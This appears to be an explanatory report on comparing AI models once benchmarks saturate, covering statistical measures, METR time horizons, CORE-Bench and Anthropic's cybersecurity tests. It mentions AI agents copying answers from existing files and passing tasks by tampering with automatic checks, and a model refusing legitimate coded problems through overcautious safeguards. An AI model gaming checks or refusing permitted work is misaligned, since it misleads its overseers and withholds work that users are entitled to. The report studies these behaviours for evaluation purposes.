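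Cognition's FrontierCode consists of 150 programming tasks based on real changes to open-source software. Neither Fable 5 nor Opus 4.8 was near the ceiling on the Main subset, so Fable 5's lead was already visible there. Fable 5 scored 1.35 times as high as Opus 4.8 on Main and 2.2 times as high on the Diamond subset. But the share of failed tasks, calculated from the pass rates in the card, was 18% lower for Fable 5 on both subsets, so whether its lead is larger on Diamond depends on the measure. Both models ran at the same effort setting. Fable 5 could fall back to Opus 4.8, which may have made both gaps smaller.

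### Success on every attempt

Pass@k counts an item as solved if the model succeeds at least once in k attempts, while all-k success requires it to succeed every time. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the model succeeds on all k with probability p^k. The table shows two pairs of models, one in the middle of the scale and one near the ceiling.

| Attempts (k) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | Gap | p = 0.97 | p = 0.99 | Gap |
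|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 97% | 99% | 2 points |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 39 points | 94% | 98% | 4 points |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 10.6 points | 74% | 90% | 17 points |
| 50 | Almost 0% | 0.001% | Almost 0 | 22% | 61% | 39 points |

For the first pair, requiring success on all ten attempts pushes both models' scores toward zero, and the gap is smaller than with one attempt. For the second pair, the gap is still growing at 50 attempts. All-k success is therefore most useful for models that already succeed almost every time.

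Counting an item as passed only if a model succeeds on all ten attempts widens the gap between two models' scores, but does not necessarily measure the difference more precisely. To detect the difference between success rates of 97% and 99% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 760 items per model with one attempt each. With all-ten success, she needs about 79 items per model, but ten attempts at each makes 790 runs. Averaging the results of those runs would detect the difference about as well.

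Measuring how often a model solves an item in all ten attempts adds new information when items vary in difficulty. Suppose two models both succeed in 90% of their attempts on a 100-item test. One always solves the same 90 items and never solves the other ten, so it solves 90% of items in all ten attempts. The other has a 90% chance of solving each item on any attempt, so it solves only about 35% of items in all ten. The average score doesn't show this difference. Real models fall between these extremes, as the best one did in FinancialAuditBench.

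As with pass@k, putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate, but this time the result is too high. A better estimate uses n attempts with c successes and calculates the chance that k attempts drawn from them are all successes:

all-k success = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For eight successes in ten attempts and k = 3, this gives 47%, while 0.8³ gives 51%.

Requiring success every time also makes a test more sensitive to faults unrelated to the model. If the test computer crashes in 1% of runs, even a perfect model would pass all ten runs on only about 90% of tasks. This measure matters mainly where nobody checks the results, since a user who can spot and rerun failures may care more about pass@k.

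### Longer chains of tasks

A long task requires a model to be reliable within a single attempt. If the model completes each step correctly with probability p and one mistake ruins the result, it gets all t steps right with probability p^t.

| Steps | 98% per step | 99% per step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 9 points |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 24 points |
| 200 | 2% | 13% | 12 points |

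Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s. The answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a 50% success rate, a model with 98% accuracy per step can complete tasks of about 34 steps, and one with 99% accuracy can complete tasks of about 69. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, even though its score on a single step rises by only one point. A benchmark of short tasks can therefore make progress appear to be slowing while models are becoming able to complete much longer tasks.

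Sinha and colleagues tested this with an exercise that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of many common words, then a list of words whose numbers it must add up. The researchers searched for the longest list that each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. It was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

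If errors were independent, those results would imply about one mistake in 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,940 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both would score above 99.9% on a test of single steps, and detecting the difference would take about 28,000 such items per model. The difference is easy to see in the long version. However, adding numbers from a list is a narrow skill, and Sinha and colleagues describe success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

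### Why errors are not independent

The formula p^t assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions and then show that the first is false for many models. When they put more wrong answers in a model's conversation history, its accuracy at turn 100 fell. This also happened with larger models, but not with versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering.

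When a single mistake fails the whole task, this effect does not lower the score, because the extra mistakes come after the first. But it does make average step accuracy a poor predictor of success on the whole task. Suppose a model completes 96% of its 50-step runs without a mistake and gets half the steps wrong in the other 4%. Its average step accuracy is 98%, for which the formula gives a success rate of 36%, but its actual success rate is 96%.

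Other effects make long chains harder than the formula predicts. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, some models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, probably because the text had become so long. A step can also succeed in a way that makes later ones difficult. *HospitalBench* (2026), a test of simulated robots on hospital chores, cites earlier work in which skills that succeeded from a clean start often stalled in the middle of a chain. For instance, a robot may put a tray down within the permitted area but at an angle that makes it hard to pick up again. *HospitalBench* therefore changes the result of one step slightly, within the range that counts as a pass, and replays the next step to see whether it still works.

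A model that notices and repairs its mistakes does better than the formula predicts. Because these effects work in opposite directions and vary between models, testers cannot calculate the gap between two models on a long task from their scores on short ones. They have to run the long task, and preferably test each step separately too.

### Relay-Bench

*Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) applies chaining to general questions. Each of its 30 private problems combines two to thirteen smaller ones, and the answer to one may be a number needed in the next. Swayne prefers this to all-k success because each problem needs only one run. If a model solves each part 90% of the time and the parts are independent, it solves 81% of two-part problems but only 25% of thirteen-part problems.

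GPT-5.5, the best of the three models tested, solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3%). With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 61%. Together, the three models gave 30 correct answers, 20 wrong answers, and 40 responses with no final answer that the scoring program could read. Two thirds of the failures therefore had no readable answer, which does not show that the model reasoned badly.

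Some runs ended early or reached a limit on tool use, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused several problems. Swayne had replaced every word in those problems with a three-letter code that the model had to translate back, and he suspects that this triggered overcautious safeguards. Only one of the readable answers from Opus 4.7 was wrong. Swayne calculates that it would have come first if it had been as accurate on the problems where it gave no readable answer. That assumption is generous to Opus 4.7, since those problems were probably harder, but the calculation shows that the ranking depends on the harness and the safeguards as well as on the ability to complete a chain.

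### Hard items chosen from one model's failures

A hard subset can make equally capable models look different. Suppose an older and a newer model are identical, and both have a 90% chance of solving any given item on a 100-item test. Each fails about ten items, mostly different ones because the failures are due to chance. If a tester builds a "hard" subset from the ten items that the older model failed, the older model's original answers score 0% on it, while the newer model's score about 90%.

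| Items | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 90% | 90% |
| The 10 that the older model failed | 0% | About 90% |
| The 10 that the newer model failed | About 90% | 0% |
| The 19 or so that either model failed | About 47% | About 47% |
| The 10 that the older model failed, after new runs of both models | About 90% | About 90% |

The older model scores zero on its own failures by definition, while the newer model has its usual 90% chance of getting each one right. Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test for small samples, would give a p-value of about 0.0001 for 0 out of 10 against 9 out of 10. That p-value would be misleading because the test assumes that the tester chose the items without looking at the results.

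Real subsets usually mix hard items with items the older model missed by chance. Suppose the older model failed ten items, five that neither model can solve and five that it missed through bad luck. The newer model scores about 47% on this subset, and the older one still scores zero. When the newer model really is better, the same bias exaggerates its lead.

The simplest remedy is to run both models again on the chosen items and discard the runs used to select them. In the example, the older model returns to about 90% and the gap disappears. The tester can also select items based on many runs, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, so that a single unlucky attempt has little influence.

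Another remedy is to choose items that a third model failed, but that model should not be more closely related to one of the compared models than to the other. On a set of mostly easy benchmarks, Chen found that errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. If a tester compares a Claude model with a GPT model on items that another Claude model failed, the comparison will probably be slightly unfair to Claude.

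The tester can also use half of the benchmark to find out which kind of task is hard, such as repairs that involve several files, and then compare the models on tasks of that kind in the held-out half. Held-out items help only if the other conditions stay the same. Anthropic reports 16.9% for Mythos 5 and 9.6% for Opus 4.8 on the public part of the Legal Agent Benchmark, and 13.3% for Fable 5 and 10.4% for Opus 4.8 on a part that the legal software company Harvey held back. The lead over Opus 4.8 shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.9, but Anthropic also switched from Mythos to Fable, so the cause could be the items or the safeguards.

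The same bias may affect two of the tests described above. Anthropic's card does not explain how Cognition chose the Diamond tasks in FrontierCode. If Cognition chose tasks that Opus 4.8 had failed, selection would account for some of the 15.9-point gap, but it would account for none if Cognition relied on the judgment of the programmers who wrote the tasks. Swayne tested models while building Relay-Bench and made problems longer when the models solved them. If he later scored the same models, their results are probably too low, which would exaggerate a successor's improvement.

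Choosing among formats creates a similar problem. If a developer compares two identical models in ten independent formats, there is a 40% chance that at least one format will show a significant difference at the 5% level. The developer can avoid this by choosing the format before seeing any results.

### When the new format tests a different skill

A sceptic can object that a gap between two models in the new format doesn't show that the old format hid a difference. The models may be equally good at recognizing a correct answer, even if one is better at producing it. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites earlier work that supports this view and notes that multiple-choice and long-form tests often measure different behaviors.

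*LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of understanding long recordings, suggests how large the difference in skill can be. The study tested five models on the same questions in both formats and sorted the results, excluding the 39% of cases where the open answer was only partly right.

| | Open answer passes | Open answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right option chosen | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong option chosen | 6% | 15% |

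When a model chose the right option, its open answer passed only about half the time. The 6% in the bottom row are harder to explain by guessing, because the models could produce the answer but did not choose it from the list. On one summary question, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four then picked a more dramatic wrong option.

The other format changes have the same problem. The environmental science study required models to write a program, so a model that understood the calculation could still fail through a programming error. A long chain tests memory and attention as well as the skill needed for each step, and the coded problems in Relay-Bench also test persistence in decoding a cipher.

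A tester can check whether a ceiling hid a difference between two models by asking harder questions in the original format. Suppose the models tie at 97% on multiple-choice questions but score 15 points apart on open-answer ones. The tester then gives both models multiple-choice questions hard enough that they get only about 60% right. If the newer model leads there too, the ceiling probably hid a real difference in the original skill. If the models still tie on a large enough set, the newer one is probably better only at producing answers.

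Ranking weaker models is another check, because they are not near the ceiling in either format. If both formats rank them in the same order, the formats probably measure similar abilities. Chandak and colleagues found that some rankings changed between multiple choice and open answers, which suggests that the abilities these formats measure only partly overlap.

The objection is a good reply to the claim that the old test understated a model's ability to recognize correct answers, but it is a weak defense of a developer who used tied multiple-choice scores to argue that a new model is no more useful for laboratory work. OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, is closer to that work than the multiple-choice original, because a scientist whose experiment has failed has no list of possible causes to choose from.

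## Measures that still separate models when single tests are saturated

When a benchmark is saturated, a tester can still compare two models without changing the benchmark's format. She can combine its results with those of harder benchmarks, estimate how long a task each model can complete, or measure how much each success costs and how reliably the model repeats it.

### One scale for many benchmarks

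The Epoch Capabilities Index places models on a common scale even if they have never taken the same benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which applies the idea behind item response theory to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

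Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose every slope is 1 and an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark, which puts it one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. A second model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, so it is two units above the first difficulty and one unit below the second. The hard benchmark is therefore three units harder. If a new model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, it is three units ahead of the old model, although the two have no test in common.

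Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to link the tests. Epoch AI rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations.

A saturated benchmark automatically has less influence on this calculation. With a slope of 1, a capability gain of 0.1 units raises a score of 50% by 2.5 points but a score of 98% by 0.2 points. Because the fit minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, a benchmark at 98% has less than a hundredth of the weight of one at 50% in estimating a model's capability.

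This method works only while harder benchmarks are available. If all but one are saturated, a new model's estimated capability depends almost entirely on its score on the remaining one. If the model saturates that one too, the data no longer set an upper limit on the estimate, and only the fit's built-in penalty on large values keeps it from rising indefinitely.

Hard benchmarks are also the least well calibrated. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models had yet scored well on them. A model that does well on such a benchmark tends to be placed too high until more results come in.

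The remaining benchmarks may also favor one developer. Several Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If most of the unsaturated benchmarks tested coding, the index would overstate Claude's general ability. Some scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, so test conditions may explain part of a gap on the index.

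### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which can include unreleased models, and cites it in system cards. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the estimate was 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5. The index had not reached a ceiling, but he objects that the Opus 5 card's tests of autonomous work were fully saturated, which left Anthropic relying on impressions.

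That number supports the view that the two models were about equally capable overall, but a 1.1-point lead is too small to rank them without a margin of error. A single number also doesn't show differences in specific abilities. According to thezvi, Opus 5 could not chain software exploits together as Mythos 5 could, and Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5.

Anthropic also uses the index to measure how fast its models improve. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, investigated this in autumn 2026 with access to internal data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been roughly twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The system card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had given a figure of about 1.7 times, and adding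 recent internal models raised it to about 1.9.

The estimate therefore depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Naam also complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report. Readers can't check whether the internal index includes enough hard benchmarks to support the trend.

### What a revision costs

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark results. Version 5.0 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

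A saturated benchmark keeps its full weight in an average of this kind. If two models tie on benchmarks that make up half of the index and are ten points apart on the rest, they are only five points apart overall. Artificial Analysis therefore has to replace benchmarks as models improve. Version 5.0 of its index includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode 2.0 and 40 of the hardest problems from the science benchmark CritPt. The company now lists earlier editions of all three as legacy evaluations, along with GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro.

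Replacing a benchmark in the index with a harder one can lower a model's index score even though the model has not changed. If a model scores 90% on a benchmark with a weight of 10% and 40% on its replacement, its index score falls by five points. In July 2026, Opus 5 set a new high of 61 on the version then in use, according to thezvi. A later model that scores lower on version 5.0 could still be better, and the only way to tell would be to run Opus 5 on version 5.0 too.

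Harder benchmarks are often short, which makes their scores noisier. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in the index, and the CritPt subset has 40 problems. Assuming a model scores around 50% on every benchmark, with one attempt per item and independent items, the standard error of its index score is about 1.5 points. This estimate excludes AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks that Artificial Analysis scores by comparing models' work in pairs. Repeated runs and item-by-item comparison would reduce the noise when comparing two models, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one is better.

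### Task length as a measure

*Frontier Lag* and other research can use the Epoch index to rank models, but the index's units have no everyday meaning. METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is easier to interpret because it is expressed in human working time. It is the time skilled people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, not the time the model runs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that the Epoch index can draw on many benchmarks because it doesn't tie capability to an outside unit, but that this also makes the index harder to interpret.

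METR first establishes how long each task takes a person, either by timing people or by estimating. In the version that METR (2026) described in March, the suite had about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempted each task eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the success rate from the task's length. With lengths on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

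P = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At a length equal to the horizon, P is 50%. If b is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is three hours.

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, which makes it attractive when ordinary benchmarks are saturated. If a model can solve tasks twice as long, its horizon doubles, whether it started at a minute or an hour. But METR can only locate the horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, if its suite contains enough tasks both shorter and longer than that.

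### Too few long tasks

Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks that take a person four hours, and the suite has only five longer tasks, each taking 16 hours. The table shows the horizon from a curve through the success rates at those two lengths.

| 16-hour tasks solved | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 8 hours |
| 2 of 5 | 12 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 28 hours |
| 4 of 5 | No finite value |

When the model solves four, it does as well on long tasks as on short ones, so the curve is flat and never falls to 50%. One more success can therefore double the estimate or remove the upper limit.

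METR had this problem with Opus 4.6 in early 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The hardest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of them. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, but the interval was too wide for Lee to say whether progress had accelerated.

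Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's task suite can reliably measure. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the model's time horizon as roughly 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The result is more useful as a lower bound than as an estimate. If a successor also scored 16 hours or more, the two results would not show which model was better.

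How a tester treats cheating can matter just as much when there are few long tasks. In the example, suppose the model solves two of the five 16-hour tasks without cheating, fails two, and passes the fifth by tampering with the automatic checks. The same runs then give a horizon of 12 hours if the tester counts the fifth task as a failure, 16 hours if she leaves it out, and 28 hours if she counts it as a success.

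The cognitive scientist Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's suite still had plenty of headroom for Mythos Preview if the tester required 80% success instead of 50%. This was a sound point at the time, since Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours, well within the range the suite measures reliably. The headroom is temporary, though. If horizons double every four months, a four-hour horizon reaches 16 hours in eight months. Marcus also objects that users learn little about a model's reliability from knowing that it succeeds half the time, and this objection applies however many long tasks METR adds.

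### Longer tasks and their limits

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could spare a month.

METR published a new assessment in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also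 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If every model fails the design task, they all get the lowest score and the task cannot separate them.

Changing the task suite changes time-horizon estimates for existing models. When METR adopted a larger suite in January 2026, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, but rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Opus 4.5 (METR, 2026). The ratio of Opus 4.5's estimated horizon to GPT-5's therefore fell by 28%, although neither model had changed.

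The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for the spread between people and for their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect all models in roughly the same way, so the ratio between two models' horizons is probably more reliable than either horizon alone. If METR used stronger programmers for the harder tasks, that could distort the trend itself, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

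Some commentators use a model's index score to estimate time horizons beyond METR's range. The two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Naam gives a rule of thumb of about five index points per doubling of the time horizon, and reports that Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These estimates extrapolate from an earlier relationship, so they add no evidence that a model can do a 40-hour task.

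Naam compares such projections with company data on everyday research work. At 80% success, he puts the task length at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments. The projected horizons were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from the people used for comparison, since a specialist may finish a task in a tenth of the time METR's generally skilled programmers need. Real assignments are also often ambiguous. The comparison is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of ordinary office work, but it does not by itself show that METR ranks models wrongly.

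### CORE-Bench after accuracy saturated

Testers can also learn more from the saturated benchmark itself. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues against retiring a benchmark as soon as accuracy stops separating models. Its test case is CORE-Bench Hard. In each task, an agent (a model and its harness) receives the code and data of a published study and must rerun the analysis to answer questions about the results.

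The team first checked whether the high scores were genuine. They read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 of the benchmark's tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as copying the answer from an existing file. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults. The corrected benchmark, version 1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new.

Accuracy remained saturated after the corrections. Across 20 configurations, the best agent solved all 39 tasks and several others solved 38. The researchers also ran 12 configurations on a separate set of 19 tasks, 17 from physics, engineering and economics and two from computer science. The top five agents were again statistically indistinguishable, so the high scores did not depend on the original fields.

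The choice of harness still made large differences. Effort settings vary somewhat between the columns of this table.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Opus 4.6 tied with its predecessor on OpenCode but solved seven more tasks on CORE-Agent. It solved every CORE-Agent task, so its predecessor solved none that it missed. If the two models were equally capable, all seven differences would favor the same model less than 2% of the time. This result is suggestive rather than conclusive because the study compared many configurations.

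Equal scores also hid different failures. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. OpenCode runs often ended in timeouts or missing software packages, while CORE-Agent runs more often computed the wrong quantity. Agents that repaired the specific fault in the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. OpenAI's Codex CLI harness made direct repairs in 82% of cases, and CORE-Agent did so in 49%.

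To measure reliability, the researchers ran five GPT models five more times each. The model with the highest average accuracy also gave the most consistent results and used the most consistent number of tokens. Part of the consistency in results is expected, because a model that almost always passes has little room to vary. The models passed 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32%. None was clearly better than chance at telling its successes from its failures, so a user could not rely on these models to flag the answers that need checking.

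Agents with the same accuracy still differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but the older model cost about 60% less. Some of the saving may come from the effort setting, since GPT-5.4 solved only one task fewer at medium effort than at high. Agents also ranked differently by token use than by cost, because developers charge different prices and some harnesses reuse stored input while CORE-Agent does not.

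The last experiment measured how much an agent helps people. Five of the authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. They attempted every paper at least once with GPT-5.4 and at least once without any generative AI, in 25 sessions of each kind. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true time saving was probably larger, because five of those sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the agent did all the work after a person had started it.

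The study had only five participants, all of whom also wrote it, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other researchers. The team measured how quickly participants reproduced results but did not check whether those results were correct. The experiment compared GPT-5.4 with no agent, so it does not show whether a newer model would help more than an older one. Testing that would require giving some participants GPT-5.4's predecessor instead of no agent. It would probably also require many more sessions, because the difference between two good agents is likely to be smaller than the difference between an agent and none.

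### Whether efficiency gains count as capability gains

A sceptic can object that being cheaper does not make a model more capable. If two models solve the same 38 tasks and one costs less, the cheaper one has shown no ability that the other lacks. Its developer could simply have cut the price.

Nadgir and colleagues reply that for most practitioners, the cost of an answer matters as much as the answer. That is a good reason to report cost, but it does not make cost a measure of capability. A stronger reply is that cost limits what a user can achieve on a fixed budget. If each attempt costs 60% less, the user can make five attempts for the previous price of two. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the user can recognize a correct result, the three extra attempts raise the chance of success from 75% to 97%.

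The objection still holds for tasks that neither model can solve, however much is spent. It also applies more strongly to prices than to counts of tokens or working steps, because a developer can cut prices without changing how the model works. Mythos Preview used about a fifth as many tokens as Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which is better evidence of a more capable model than a lower price would be. But the lower token count may mean only that the developer trained the model to stop sooner.

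METR's expenditure horizon combines cost with the ability to produce something new. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible. Six models started from an already highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 each per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 shortened the training by about 1% and 1.5%. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. These values are rough because METR considers its estimate of human costs, about $2,500 for each 1% gain, very uncertain. But lower prices alone could not explain why the newer models found improvements that the older ones missed within the same spending limit.

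## What saturated tests showed and missed in Claude models

Anthropic ran several cybersecurity tests on successive Claude models between November 2025 and November 2026. Two of those models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, both got a perfect score on the easiest test but scored very differently on harder ones. Over the same period, most of Anthropic's tests of whether its models could automate research stopped being useful for safety decisions, and the company came to rely on staff surveys and its own judgment.

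### Cybench scores from one attempt and from thirty

Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 security exercises from four competitions. According to AI World, the hardest took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours. Accounts of Claude's results differ, partly because Anthropic changed the set of exercises and the grading from one system card to the next.

| System card | Exercises run | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
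|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 39 | 82% | | |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 37 | 79% | 93% | |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 35 | 89% | 100% | 100% |

All of these scores are pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. In the last row, the two older models' scores come from *Section 3*, a summary of the card's cybersecurity chapter, which gives them as read from a chart. Anthropic also reports a score of about 100% in the Opus 4.6 card, but that score is pass@30, which allows 30 attempts.

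Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both have a pass@1 of 100% in the Mythos Preview card. AI World compares the pass@30 figure for Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview's 100% on the first attempt, which suggests that only the newer model can succeed without repeated tries, but the card does not support that reading.

Anthropic dropped two exercises and corrected grading errors that had marked some successful answers as wrong, which helped raise Opus 4.6's score from 93% to 100%. Even if Opus 4.6 had nearly always failed the two dropped exercises, leaving them out would have raised its score only to about 98%, so the corrected grading or differences between runs must account for the rest. A reader who compared the 93% in one card with the 100% in the next would have seen a seven-point gain that disappeared once Anthropic scored both models the same way.

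The tied Cybench scores are very weak evidence about which model is better. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 attempts, ten at each exercise, but its true success rate could still be 99.1%. Opus 4.6 made 30 attempts at each exercise, and a score that rounds to 1.00 could include up to five failures in 1,050 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about its best models.

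### CyberGym and a simulated network

In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the model receives a general description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to reproduce the flaw. With one attempt per task, Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Opus 4.6 67% and Mythos Preview 83%. Mythos Preview failed about half as many tasks as Opus 4.6, and the 16-point gap between them is about ten times its standard error if the tasks are independent.

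Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current cyber evaluations, citing a CyberGym score of 66% as an example. Anthropic added that it could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress. That was premature for CyberGym, because a third of the tasks were still unsolved and the benchmark later showed a large difference between Opus 4.6 and the next model.

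The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two models on a simulated corporate network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

The Mythos Preview result is a finish rate, while the Opus 4.6 result is an average number of steps. The finish rate alone shows that Mythos Preview could sometimes complete the chain, but not that it usually got further than Opus 4.6. A model that finished three attempts and completed no steps in the other seven would average 9.6 steps, fewer than Opus 4.6. Ten attempts is also a small sample. If Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts and finished none, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about one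 time in five.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed that one. The rise from three to six on the network could easily be luck, but the result on the second simulation also suggests an improvement. By then the strongest models had saturated AISI's test suite as well, and AISI was building harder simulations with active defenses.

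A token limit may have lowered some results. Anthropic reports that in tests by outside partners, Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit, so the partners' results are lower bounds. In separate tests by the security company XBOW, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, The Decoder reports.

### Firefox 147 with and without its two most useful bugs

Anthropic and Mozilla worked together to find and fix flaws in version 147 of Mozilla's Firefox browser. Anthropic then turned that version into a test. The model being tested receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered and tries to develop one into a working demonstration that it can control the program. The test uses Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's outer defenses, so it does not measure whether a model could attack a complete browser.

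Each model made five attempts from each of the 50 groups, for a total of 250. The grader scored each attempt as no progress, partial control or full success. *Firefox 147*, from the same notes as *Section 3*, lists the results on the full set.

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs, partial or full success | 4.4% | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| All bugs, full success | About 0% | 0.8% | 72.4% |
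| Two most useful bugs removed, partial or full success | 12.0% | 7.6% | 85.2% |

This test shows a very large difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview that Cybench could not detect. But it covers less than its 50 starting points suggest. Mythos Preview could choose which crash to develop, and Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, wherever it had started. The 250 attempts were therefore closer to repeated tries at two bugs than to a broad sample.

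Anthropic checked this by removing the two bugs and rerunning the test. Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, but its combined rate of partial and full success was as high as before (85.2%). Scoring that gave credit for partial control would therefore have hidden the drop. Whether a test has room to separate models can depend on the scoring rule as well as on the items.

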